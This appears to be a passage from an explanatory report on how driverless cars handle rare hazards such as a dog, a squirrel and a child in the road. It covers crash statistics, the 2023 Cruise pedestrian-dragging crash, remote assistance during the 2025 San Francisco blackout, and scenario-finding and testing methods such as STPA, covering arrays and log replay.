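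### How often other drivers hit driverless cars from behind

The two investigations looked for crashes after hard braking, so they can't show whether driverless cars are hit from behind more often than other cars. The best independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same areas, excluding freeways. The researchers read each crash narrative and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police.

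Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, but this figure is based on 13 crashes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often, so the true rate could be the same as for human drivers. Waymo's own study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), found no crash type that was significantly more frequent for Waymo over 56.7 million miles.

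*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined driverless crashes across all companies from 2021 to 2024. In rear-end crashes that led to an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, the driverless car was hit from behind about eight times for every time it hit another vehicle. Among human drivers the ratio is one to one. The eight-to-one ratio alone is not evidence that driverless cars brake badly, because a company whose cars rarely hit anything will always have a crash record dominated by other people's mistakes.

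Abrupt braking could still explain some of the rear-end crashes. Jang found no sign of this, because driverless cars were stationary in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human drivers. This is a weak check, since a car that has braked abruptly may still be moving when the vehicle behind hits it. The number of rear-end crashes per mile is better evidence. If needless braking were common enough to be the main source of risk, Waymo's cars would probably be hit from behind more often per mile than human drivers' cars, and they don't seem to be.

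### Steering into a second road user

At 25 mph, swerving rarely beats braking. To move 2 m sideways and straighten up again, a car needs about 12 m of road, even if all 7 m/s² of its grip goes into steering. With the same grip, it can brake to a stop in 8.9 m. Without straightening up, it can be 2 m over after about 8.4 m, but by then it is pointing across the next lane at about 27 degrees, and anyone in that lane has had less than a second's warning.

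Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while swerving distance grows only in proportion to it, so above about 33 mph a car needs less road to swerve than to stop. A developer can therefore justify strongly favoring straight-line braking on residential streets and favoring it less on faster roads.

Crashes in which a driverless car swerves into somebody seem uncommon. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were in 77% fewer sideswipes per mile than human-driven cars. Jang found that when a driverless car and another vehicle travelling the same way sideswiped each other, the driverless car was stationary 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. The stationary cars can't have swerved into anybody, but the high proportion also suggests that other drivers quite often clip driverless cars that have stopped where people don't expect it.

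The evidence from Cruise suggests that stopping in a traffic lane is less dangerous than it sounds. None of the incidents NHTSA reviewed in which a Cruise car became immobilised led to a crash or an injury, and the agency said the risk depended heavily on where the car was and whether its hazard lights made it visible. But stranded robotaxis blocked traffic and fire crews in San Francisco for months in 2023, and the city complained loudly. A developer under that kind of pressure has a reason to make its cars clear the lane as soon as they can.

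### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi was waiting at a red light in San Francisco next to a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green and both moved off. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from the redacted report of a technical investigation that Cruise commissioned. Times in the table are relative to the robotaxi's impact with the woman. The last column gives the assumption, usually unstated, that would have had to be true for the car's behavior to be safe.

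| Time | Event | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 to 5.3 seconds before | She crosses the robotaxi's lane while it speeds up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph | Once out of the lane, she will stay out |
| 4.8 to 2.9 seconds before | She stops in the next lane and the Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Other road users will not collide |
| 2.0 seconds before | The software drops her track | Somebody without a track is not there |
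| 0.78 to 0.25 seconds before | She enters the robotaxi's lane 6.6 m ahead, and the software takes half a second to command braking | A fast reaction makes caution unnecessary |
| Impact | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph and the software registers a side impact | The tracking data show where contact occurred |
| 1.8 seconds after | The robotaxi stops, then starts to pull over 0.05 seconds later | After a side impact, the car's path is clear |
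| 3.8 to 8.8 seconds after | A wheel spins against her body and the car gradually stops, having dragged her 20 feet (6 m) | A spinning wheel is only a loss of grip |

The software correctly predicted at first that the woman would leave the robotaxi's lane before the car reached the crosswalk, but the car should not have accelerated on that basis. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to reduce speed, and doing so would probably have prevented the second collision. Under the braking assumptions used for the squirrel, the dog and the child, a car travelling at 10 mph stops in 3.7 m, short of a person who enters its lane 6.6 m ahead. At 18.4 mph, the robotaxi's actual speed, the car would have hit that person at about 13 mph.

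The investigators said that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her by braking the moment she entered its lane. If it braked at 7 m/s², its total system delay could have been no more than about 0.2 seconds, which is hard to achieve. The criticism that the car should have been going more slowly is easier to defend.

Nearly five seconds before the impact, the software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but it had no way to account for the two hitting each other. Cruise staff later called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that the woman might just as easily have seen the Nissan coming and run back the way she came, which would have put her in front of the robotaxi even if the Nissan had not hit her. The software needed only to slow down for somebody stranded in traffic one lane away, whether or not it could predict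 the crash.

The software no longer recognised the woman as a pedestrian, but it detected something in the road ahead and braked in case it was a person. It braked too late to reduce the impact speed by more than 0.5 mph.

After the impact, she was so close to the robotaxi that its bodywork hid much of her from the lidar. The collision software relied on poor tracking data from just before the impact and classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after a side impact. An error in the car's map also contributed to the decision to move. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them. The investigators conceded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

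The robotaxi had already stopped before it dragged the pedestrian, which was the worst part of the incident. It moved again because its software was trying to reach a minimal risk condition out of the traffic lane. Koopman points out that, despite its name, this condition does not guarantee the lowest risk. His *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that Cruise may have chosen an immediate pull-over because the public had criticized its cars for blocking lanes. This is a plausible guess, and if it is right, a remedy for one cascade produced another.

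The woman survived with severe injuries. When Cruise briefed state and federal regulators the next day, it did not volunteer that the car had dragged her. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later.

### What the recall changed

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a software update for 950 cars that changed only how they detect collisions and choose what to do afterwards. Cruise said that a car with the update would have stayed still after hitting the woman on 2 October. The report describes no change to the car's acceleration towards the crosswalk, its forecast, which did not account for the Nissan, or its failure to keep track of the woman. An updated car might therefore have hit her just as hard.

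According to the filing, the Nissan also threw her onto the ground in front of the robotaxi, and the defect could arise with a pedestrian low on the ground. In Koopman's account, she was first at least partly on the robotaxi's hood, as Cruise's remote staff reported seeing on video. Engineers who tested the fix only with a person lying in the road would have missed the sequence that the staff described.

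Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Almost no driver would ever see one. But Waymo's cars drove about 40 million miles without a human driver in 2024, according to the company figures that Teoh and colleagues used. A fleet driving that far each year with Cruise's defect would have such a collision between four times a year and once every two and a half years.

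### KitKat and the decision to move off

Two years later, on 27 October 2025, a Waymo car pulling out into traffic in the same city killed KitKat, a cat that lived in a Mission District corner shop. Changing Lanes reports that Waymo said the cat "darted under the vehicle as it began to pull away".

If KitKat ran under the car as it started to move, a check made beforehand would have found nothing. A cat running at 5 m/s covers a metre in a fifth of a second, so the sensors have to keep watching the sides of the car as the wheels start to turn, and the car has to be able to stop almost at once. If KitKat was already underneath while the car was waiting, the car had a much better chance of avoiding the death, because a system that had tracked a cat going under and not coming out could have kept the car still. Waymo's statement describes the first case, so it attributes the death to the cat's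 timing rather than to the software losing track of the cat.

The newsletter Changing Lanes suggests that a gap in what the car can sense contributed to the KitKat case, though it presents this as a guess. Lidar typically can't resolve objects closer than 30 to 50 cm, and cameras mounted at windscreen height can't see beneath the car, so the software has to infer what is there from earlier observations. The newsletter also notes that a dog killed by a Waymo in 2023 and a Labrador injured by a Cruise car six weeks later were both hit near the kerb, at low speed, around a pick-up or drop-off. It acknowledges that three cases are too few to establish a pattern. In June 2026, by contrast, a Waymo doing 16 mph hit a dog that ran out in front of it.

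The obvious remedies have drawbacks. Cameras low on the bodywork get dirty and hit kerbs. A car that scans all round for 15 seconds and then drives away at walking pace holds up buses and bicycles, and may get hit from behind. A warning sound before moving might help with a child, but a frightened cat could run in either direction.

After a car has stopped for a chase involving a squirrel, a dog and a child, the squirrel may be underneath it and the child may be crouching by the bumper, holding the dog's collar, too low and too close for the sensors to detect. A moving car eventually has to delete the tracks of people and animals it no longer detects, but a stopped car can keep them longer. If a track ended beside the car and the software never detected that person or animal leaving, the car should assume they are still there. Koopman draws the same lesson from the Cruise crash, that a car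 should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who may be underneath it.

A strict rule will sometimes strand a car because the software missed a squirrel running off. Then somebody else has to look.

### What a remote helper can do

Cruise's remote staff were in Arizona. They had no steering wheels and did not continuously monitor the cars' driving, but stepped in only when a car sent a request for help. Koopman argues that this kind of help depends on four things going right, and the Cruise crash was a test of most of them.

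The car has to detect when it needs help, which is difficult because machine-learning models tend to be overconfident. Cruise's car sent a request for help after the collision, but its software moved the car without waiting for an answer.

The helper has to understand the scene, including whether something is under the wheels, and may need to review earlier events to tell whether a person on the ground was struck or tripped. The recordings that Cruise's car sent to Arizona showed the first collision but not the dragging. The staff also had live video and sound within five seconds, and they saw and heard enough to know that the car had hit somebody, but a bystander made the emergency call. Cruise still classed the crash as minor at first, based on the remote team's description, and took two hours to upgrade it.

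The helper also needs enough time and enough control over the car to do something useful. Koopman thinks understanding a complex scene could take tens of seconds or longer. Some companies may forbid helpers from moving a car remotely, for safety reasons.

Finally, someone has to guard against the helper's mistakes. If a car can't tell whether a light is red and the helper wrongly says it is green, the software has no basis for overruling the answer, so the protection has to come from training, qualifying and monitoring helpers.

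For the squirrel, the dog and the child, time is what decides where a helper is any use.

| Decision | Time available | Could a helper make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Brake for a child 12 m ahead at 25 mph | 1.1 seconds | No |
| Slow down for the dog, when the child is 2 seconds behind it | 2 seconds | No |
| Get past a dog that has lain down in the road | As long as the car can safely wait | Yes |
| Move off when a child may be beside or under the car | As long as the car can safely wait | Yes |

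At 25 mph, a car covers 56 m in the five seconds that Cruise's staff took to connect, and more than 220 m in the 20 seconds that a helper might need to understand the scene. A faster connection would not fix this, because most of the delay comes from a person working out what is happening. Once the car has stopped, waiting 20 seconds does very little harm. If Cruise's car had waited that long on 2 October, it would have blocked only one lane at half past nine in the evening, and the staff in Arizona might have kept it still.

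### The San Francisco power cut

Remote assistance is also weak when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco cut off 130,000 customers at its peak and turned off the traffic lights at major junctions. Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

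Dark traffic lights are a familiar hazard, and Waymo had prepared for them. Its cars are supposed to treat one as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm the decision. Waymo said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog that delayed some responses and added to the congestion (quoted in Hoodline, 2025). Each request was reasonable, but hundreds arriving together caused the trouble.

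Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 helpers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day, ten requests arrive each minute and nobody waits. If a power cut raises this to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait another 15 minutes. Hiring ten more helpers would stop the queue growing. Software that sent a third fewer requests would also stop it, and would keep reducing requests in later power cuts.

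The queue can also grow because a waiting car obstructs others, which may then need help too. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Freeing them may mean moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that handles each car's request separately.

As the blackout went on, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo has since been giving its cars more information about regional power cuts. That should reduce the number of requests in future blackouts, but it would help less in emergencies where something other than a power cut makes the cars uncertain.

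The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a connection can't ask its remote helpers what to do. It needs a safe way to behave on its own until the network returns, preferably somewhere that leaves room for a fire engine. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

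Regulators would have little crash data to check such a proof against. Teoh and colleagues found that the federal crash database does not distinguish between a person steering a car remotely and a person only advising it. Jang found that companies also fill in the operator field differently. Cruise entered a remote operator for its driverless crashes, while Waymo, which also uses remote assistance, entered "none".

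## How unusual scenarios are found

Developers look for unusual scenarios in two ways. They ask what could make the car do something dangerous, which can produce scenarios that have never happened. They also search records of real driving for dangerous or strange events, which can turn up scenarios nobody would have thought of, such as a woman in a wheelchair chasing a duck.

### Known and unknown hazards

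ISO 21448, the main standard for this work, covers cars that behave dangerously even though nothing has broken. It divides scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous for the car in question (International Organization for Standardization, 2022). The examples in the table do not come from the standard.

| | Not hazardous for this car | Hazardous for this car |
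|---|---|---|
| Known to the developer | Area 1: a dog crosses far ahead | Area 2: a child runs out from behind a parked van |
| Unknown to the developer | Area 4: a dog crosses in a Halloween costume | Area 3: a chase that nobody has thought of and the car handles badly |

Once someone has thought of the chase, it is a known scenario and no longer belongs in Area 3. If tests show that the car handles it safely, it belongs in Area 1. If not, the developer has to change the car or restrict where it drives. According to *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, by ASAM, an association that writes standards for vehicle testing, the developer has to show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and that its chance of meeting an unknown, unsafe one is low enough.

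The standard focuses the search on "triggering conditions", specific conditions in a scenario that set off a reaction by the system and may lead to a hazardous event. A triggering condition does harm by exposing a weakness in the design. For example, a large dog runs in front of a small child (the triggering condition), and the software merges the two into one object (the weakness), so the car plans only for the dog. Engineers can therefore find scenarios before they happen by listing weaknesses and asking what would expose each one.

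### A hazard analysis of the chase

Engineers have older methods for working out how accidents can happen. Adee, in a doctoral thesis on highly automated driving, notes that ISO 21448 refers to fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to its possible causes, and to failure mode and effects analysis, which works forwards from the ways a part can fail. Both methods come from fields of engineering where accidents are usually caused by a broken part, but a driverless car can hit a child even when all its parts are working.

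Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT, starts from commands instead. The analyst names the harm to avoid, draws a diagram of what controls what, and asks how each command could be unsafe in four ways: the car never gives the command, gives it when doing so causes harm, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or ends it too soon or too late. The table shows these four cases for the command to slow down.

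| How the command is unsafe | Example from the chase | Scenario to test |
|---|---|---|
| Never given | The car does not slow for the dog | The dog clears the lane just before the child appears |
| Given when it does harm | The car brakes hard for the squirrel | A motorcyclist is following closely |
| Given at the wrong time | The car starts to slow only when the dog enters its lane | The child is one second behind the dog |
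| Ended too soon or too late | The car speeds up before it has passed the gap that the dog came from | The child comes out five seconds after the dog |

The analyst then asks why the software would give each unsafe command. The car might speed up too soon because the planner treats the danger as over once the dog has left the lane, or because the tracker has lost the dog and the planner no longer has a reason to drive slowly. These causes need separate tests, since fixing one would not fix the other. The analyst finds more scenarios by asking the same four questions about the commands to steer, stay still and move off. In one of them, the car sets off while the child is crouching by the bumper.

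An analyst can identify a dangerous situation without predicting the full sequence of events that leads to it. Before the Cruise crash, an analyst asking when it would be unsafe for a car to move off after a collision could easily have answered "when somebody is under the car".

However, STPA depends on the analyst's idea of how the system works. It would probably have missed the trouble with bright yellow clothing that Koopman's team found, because nobody had a reason to suspect it. It also doesn't show how often a scenario occurs, so developers need data both to find unsuspected problems and to estimate how common each scenario is.

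### Crash reports, near misses and hard braking

Crash reports are one source of unusual scenarios. In *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles*, Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel (2024) used 588 crash records to sort the things that can cause trouble for a driverless car into 15 classes within three broad categories. They then checked this classification against 117 more reports from California. The elements can occur one after another or at the same time, so a developer could use the list to assemble a hazard sequence.

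The 588 crashes clustered around a few causes, so the researchers added cases from news headlines and their own experience. They argue that a purely data-driven list is likely to be incomplete because it covers only events that have already happened.

Near misses are much more common than crashes. A typical way to find them is to calculate the time to collision, which is the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which they are closing. If a child chasing a dog emerges 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 25 mph, the time to collision is 1.1 seconds. If the car has already slowed to 10 mph for the dog, it is 2.7 seconds. A filter that keeps only cases under two seconds would save the first and discard the second, although the same chase happened in both.

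The filter would also discard a near miss in which the car ignores the dog and passes the gap a second before the child runs out behind the car. A different measure, post-encroachment time, would catch this because it records the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it.

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, point out that such measures usually consider two vehicles at a time and apply fixed thresholds, so they can miss danger that arises when several road users affect one another. They instead use a neural network to predict a risk score for the whole scene. On one set of recordings it scored 0.792, meaning that it would rank a hazardous scene above an ordinary one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to help decide which scenes people should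 watch first, but not to discard the rest.

Hard braking is even easier to search for, because the car records its own deceleration. The search returns false alarms along with real hazards, and it misses every hazard the car did not brake for. If the Avride car in Austin never slowed for the duck, as a resident said, the search would not find that collision.

Some developers deliberately set aside the strangest events and look for failures that recur. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a tool called Meteor that searches millions of hours of driving for such failures. In one example, Meteor finds that the driving software missed certain hazards and generates a hypothesis that the software has trouble with small, low objects that blend into the road. It then searches for similar scenes to test the hypothesis and, if the hypothesis holds up, selects examples for training.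 A companion tool generates artificial versions of the scenes with different lighting, weather and obstacles.

Mobileye says Meteor is not meant to pursue "black swan" events, meaning essentially unrepeatable combinations of rare conditions. The full chase might be one. The approach would still help if the car struggled with the chase because of a weakness that also shows up elsewhere, such as poor detection of partly hidden pedestrians. It would help much less if the car handled the dog and the child well separately and failed only when they appeared together. Mobileye gives no figures for how much either tool improves its cars.

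### How WOD-E2E and nuReasoning select clips

Two public datasets show how researchers pick out rare scenes from fleet logs. The earlier one is Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which contains 4,021 driving segments, each 20 seconds long. Xu, Lin and colleagues give the total as about 12 hours, but the segments add up to about 22 hours.

Waymo's selection rules cover situations such as pedestrians crossing where something blocks the view, cyclists losing control, vehicles cutting in aggressively and animals on the road. The rules use labels that Waymo's software has attached to the logs, including objects, tracks and predictions. To find scenes the rules don't describe, the researchers used Google's Gemini to search for unusual objects.

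To check the method, Xu and colleagues applied it to 6,391,012 miles of recent driving. The automatic stage kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. People reviewed those miles and kept about 30%, or roughly 2,070 miles, which is 0.03% of the total.

That is about one mile in 3,100, so a robotaxi driving 100 miles a day would come across such a mile roughly once a month. These scenes are far more common than the surprises in Koopman's calculation, which each appear once in 100 billion miles.

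Each segment also gets only one of 11 labels. Animals come under "foreign object debris" and children under "pedestrians", so a segment showing a child chasing a dog would have to go under one or the other. A developer could not find that sequence from the label alone.

The newer dataset uses a vision-language model to screen clips first. In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the robotaxi company Motional, started with more than 100,000 30-second clips from logs that engineers had already filtered. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the front-camera view of each clip at one frame per second. They asked it to describe the scene and the car's behavior, identify anything unusual, decide whether it had affected the car, and assess danger and rarity. The model then scored the clip from 1 to 10.

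| Score | Meaning | Share of the final dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Ordinary driving | None |
| 3–4 | Something unusual, but the car had no need to react | None |
| 5–6 | The car clearly adjusted, for example by slowing or yielding | 81.3% |
| 7–8 | The car had to manage raised risk, for example by braking strongly | 18.3% |
| 9–10 | Extremely rare, with a collision imminent or a highly unusual hazard | 0.4% |

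Clips that scored 5 or more went to human experts, who confirmed 81.72% of them. The final dataset has 20,000 clips, each trimmed to 20 seconds around the moment the car had to decide what to do. Only about 80 scored 9 or 10.

Training on scenes chosen this way seems to help. Huang and colleagues trained the same driving model separately on their dataset, nuReasoning, and on NAVSIM, an established collection of driving data. On nuReasoning's test scenes, it scored 65 out of 100 after training on nuReasoning and 53 after training on NAVSIM. Some of the gap may come from camera differences, since nuReasoning's training and test scenes were recorded with the same setup.

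### What the filters miss

The nuReasoning score depends mainly on how the car reacted and less on rarity. Huang and colleagues told the model to give a lower score if a critical object was visible but did not influence the car. This excludes clips in which a dog sits harmlessly on the pavement. Unless something else in the clip raises the score, it also tends to exclude clips in which the car should have slowed for the dog but didn't, which are the ones a developer looking for weaknesses would want most.

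At one frame per second, the footage can also miss part of a chase. A dog running at 5 m/s crosses a 3.5 m lane in 0.7 seconds, so it may not be in the lane in any frame. The front camera also would not show a motorcyclist approaching from behind.

The experts agreed with 81.72% of the model's choices, but this figure doesn't measure how many good clips the model missed. If every confirmed clip went into the dataset, the model selected about 24,500 clips for the experts to review and rejected at least 75,000. If 2% of the rejected clips were worth keeping, the model missed at least 1,500. The experts could estimate the actual number by watching a random sample of the rejected clips. At 2%, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 clips worth keeping.

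A more basic problem is that a model may not recognize what it has not learned. Waymo's rules can find an animal only if its labelling software identified it as one, so a search for animals would miss a squirrel labelled as a leaf. Software that labels logs afterwards can be more accurate than the software in the car, because it has more time and can use frames from after the event. But if developers trained both on the same data, both may fail to recognize the same things.

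A general model such as Gemini is trained on far more than driving data, so it should recognize many objects that a driving dataset lacks. But it also has blind spots, which can be hard to notice if the same model checks the results. Xu and colleagues used Gemini to find some of their scenes and then used a version of Gemini to score how rare the dataset's scenes were. The dataset scored well above others, but that is weak evidence about kinds of scene that Gemini doesn't rate as unusual.

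Some searches can find unusual scenarios even if the software didn't recognize anything unusual. A developer can compare each forecast in the log with what happened a few seconds later. If the software gave a dog a 5% chance of turning back and it did, the clip stands out, even if the software misidentified the dog as a fox. Developers can also search for disagreements between sensors, such as when lidar detects something solid and the camera software reports an empty road. Neither search would find an object that every sensor missed.

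### Testing hazards together and apart

Once developers have found individual hazards, they can combine them. In *Ozone*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a research platform with a library of 125 simulated test cases. Its hazards come from defects in real roads, such as misleading signs, worn lane markings and curves with a limited view. They fall into 14 categories and occur in urban, suburban, mountain and highway settings. Language models helped combine these hazards with fog, heavy rain, glare, aggressive merging and pedestrians coming out of blind spots.

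The library also includes cases that isolate individual hazards, which helps testers work out why a car failed. For example, a car might leave its lane when the markings are worn and the sun is low. If it also does so on worn markings under a cloudy sky, the low sun may not have contributed. If it handles each hazard alone, the problem is the combination.

The same method works for the chase, but removing the dog can make the test harder, because the car then has no reason to slow down before the child appears. A developer who ran only the full chase would conclude that the car can handle a child running out, even though it had been tested only with the dog as a warning.

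The Ozone library collects conditions more than sequences. Worn markings and fog, for example, are both present from the start, so their order doesn't matter. Zheng and colleagues also don't report pass rates for the driving software they tried, so it is hard to tell how much difficulty the combinations add.

The number of possible combinations quickly exceeds the number of scenarios in the library. With 14 hazards, four settings and six complications that may each be present or absent, there are 14 × 4 × 64 = 3,584 possible cases, though some would make no sense. A developer who can run only 125 cases needs a good way to choose which ones.

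### Covering every order of three events

A covering array is a set of tests chosen so that every combination of a few factors appears at least once. Suppose a street can be light or dark, wet or dry, and lined with parked cars or clear. There are eight combinations of all three factors, but four tests cover every pair of conditions:

- light, dry and clear
- light, wet and lined with parked cars
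- dark, dry and lined with parked cars
- dark, wet and clear

These tests would reveal a car that fails whenever the street is dark and wet, but would miss one that fails only when the street is also lined with parked cars.

*Towards Unified Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2016) points out that traditional covering arrays assume the order of the factors has no effect, but many programs respond differently to an event depending on what came before it. *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing* (Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues, 2012) introduced sequence covering arrays for such cases. In a three-event array, every possible order of any three events appears in at least one test, although other events may come between them.

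The squirrel, the dog and the child can appear in six orders, and each order needs its own test. Adding a fourth event, such as the door of a parked van opening, raises the number of possible orders to 24, but six tests are still enough to cover every order of any three events. The table uses the six tests in NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* but replaces the letters with the events of the chase.

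| Test | Order of events | Order of the squirrel, the dog and the child |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Squirrel, door, dog, child | Squirrel, dog, child |
| 2 | Dog, squirrel, child, door | Dog, squirrel, child |
| 3 | Dog, door, child, squirrel | Dog, child, squirrel |
| 4 | Child, squirrel, dog, door | Child, squirrel, dog |
| 5 | Child, door, dog, squirrel | Child, dog, squirrel |
| 6 | Door, squirrel, child, dog | Door removed: squirrel, child, dog |

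The last column contains all six orders of the squirrel, the dog and the child. Crossing out the squirrel instead leaves all six orders of the dog, the child and the door, and crossing out the dog or the child also leaves all six orders of the remaining three events. Each test contains four groups of three events, so the six tests cover each of the 6 × 4 = 24 possible ordered trios exactly once.

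The saving grows quickly as events are added because the number of tests rises only with the logarithm of the number of events. Ten events have 3,628,800 possible orders, but NIST lists an array that covers every ordered trio of events in 14 tests. For 50 events, 34 tests cover all 117,600 ordered trios.

Unfortunately, each of those 34 tests contains all 50 events in a row. Such long tests work for many computer systems because they stay in the state that an earlier event left them in. In the failure reports that NIST reviewed, failures generally depended on whether one event had happened at any point before another, not immediately before it. For example, a device might fail only if another device was already connected. But a squirrel that crossed the road 40 hazards ago doesn't affect how a car handles a child now.

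For a car, the three hazards usually have to be close together. A run of 50 hazards contains only 48 groups of three in a row, so covering all 117,600 trios with consecutive hazards would take at least 2,450 runs. *Ensuring Reliability through Combinatorial Sequence Coverage* (Raunak, Kuhn and Kacker, 2025) discusses separate measures for adjacent and non-adjacent combinations, and the adjacent measure seems to suit driving better. The small example largely avoids the problem because its four events, each a second apart, all fit within three seconds.

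Some orders are also impossible or change the meaning of the test. Kuhn and colleagues tested a real system in which an operator had to open an application before running a scan. They repaired the invalid tests by swapping steps or replacing them with valid variations. In the chase, a child who comes out before the dog can't be chasing it. That test may still be worth running, but a developer has to decide why the child is there and how the dog should react.

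### Whether a few factors are enough

Covering arrays are useful only if most failures depend on a small number of factors. SigmaZone's *Covering Arrays*, a guide from a software vendor, lists three studies by Kuhn and others, from 2001 to 2004, as the main evidence that they do. One analysed 15 years of medical device recalls. The studies generally found that one or two factors trigger most software failures, and that the more factors a failure requires, the rarer it is.

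However, testing pairs of events is not always enough. Kuhn and colleagues used an array that covered every order of three events to test the system with the scan, which connects several devices to a laptop. The errors they found included several that no order of two events could explain. Testing only pairs would have taken two tests instead of 12, but it would have missed those errors.

Tests of driving may need to combine more factors than that. A car might hit the child only if it is going fast, the road is wet, the child is close and the software is slow to respond. An array that covers every combination of three conditions could miss this combination of four. The evidence on software failures also comes from conventional programs, whereas a neural network can respond to a combination of thousands of pixel values that no tester would list as factors.

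Developers can avoid testing some combinations of conditions by testing the worst values together. A car that stops in time at its highest speed, on the wettest road and for the closest child should also stop in easier conditions. But this works only if changing each factor in one direction always makes the test harder, which isn't true of timing.

Suppose a car at 25 mph starts braking at 3 m/s² when the dog appears. It slows to 10 mph, and three seconds after the dog appeared, it starts to speed up again at 2 m/s². The child always emerges 8 m ahead of the car, and the car begins full braking at 7 m/s² half a second later.

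| Time between the dog and the child | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | Hits the child at about 9 mph |
| 1 second | Stops |
| 2 seconds | Stops |
| 3 seconds | Stops |
| 4 seconds | Stops |
| 5 seconds | Hits the child at about 14 mph |

The car is safe only for gaps between about 0.8 and 4.2 seconds. A developer who tested gaps of one, two, three and four seconds would see the car pass every test and could reasonably conclude that timing doesn't matter. A covering array can include every order of events and every listed gap and still miss the failures at shorter and longer gaps, because somebody has to choose which gaps to list. Recordings of real chases would help with that choice, even if there are too few to train the car.

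## How rare scenarios are tested before release

Before release, a developer needs to know how a driverless car would respond if a dog chased a squirrel into the street and a child ran after the dog. Testing this with a real child would be unsafe, but the developer can replay a recording of a similar chase, simulate one, generate one with a neural network, or stage one on a test track with dummies.

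| Test | Sensor data | How the child and the animals respond to the car | Brakes and tyres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Real, until the car leaves the recorded path | They don't | Simulated |
| Closed-loop simulation | Calculated or left out | By a script or a model | Simulated |
| Generative world model | Generated by a neural network | As the engineers or the network choose | Simulated |
| Test track | Real, but from dummies | They don't | Real |

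### Log replay

In log replay, a developer runs new software on an old recording. This tests detection well because the sensor data are real, down to the two lidar points that a squirrel might return at 30 m. An engineer can check whether the new software detects a dog sooner than the old version did.

Replaying a recorded drive is a poor test of driving because nothing in the recording responds to the car. The replay can therefore produce collisions that are not evidence against the new software. Suppose the recorded car passed a dog at 25 mph, and the new software brakes for the dog at 3 m/s². After two seconds, the simulated car is 6 m behind where the cameras were, so the recorded images show the street from the wrong position. If another car was following 10 m behind, it never slows down, and it drives through the back of the simulated car about 2.6 seconds after the braking starts.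 If a child waited for the recorded car to pass before running out, the child now runs into the side of the slower simulated car.

*Dash2Sim* tested driving software in simulated work zones, first with other road users following their recorded paths and then with road users that could react. When they could react, one learned planner's collision rate fell from 51.8% to 39.1%. The rate for the best planner, which combined learning with fixed rules, fell from 4.7% to 1.6%. Some of the drop may come from simulated drivers who avoid collisions better than real drivers do.

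Recordings also can't show what the software would have done if a safety driver hadn't taken over just before a possible crash. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) used "what if" simulations to estimate what would have happened without the takeover, and reported the predicted contacts alongside Waymo's real collisions.

### Closed-loop simulation

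In closed-loop simulation, the car's actions change what happens next. At each step, the simulator computes what the sensors would detect, the driving software chooses an action, and the simulator moves the car and the other road users. If the car slows for a dog, its view of the street changes and the driver behind can brake.

The simplest simulators skip the sensors and give the planner a perfect list of objects. This can test whether the planner keeps the car slow after the dog has gone, but not whether the software fails to detect the squirrel or merges the dog and the child into one object. More elaborate simulators, such as the one behind Fail2Drive, also generate camera images and lidar readings.

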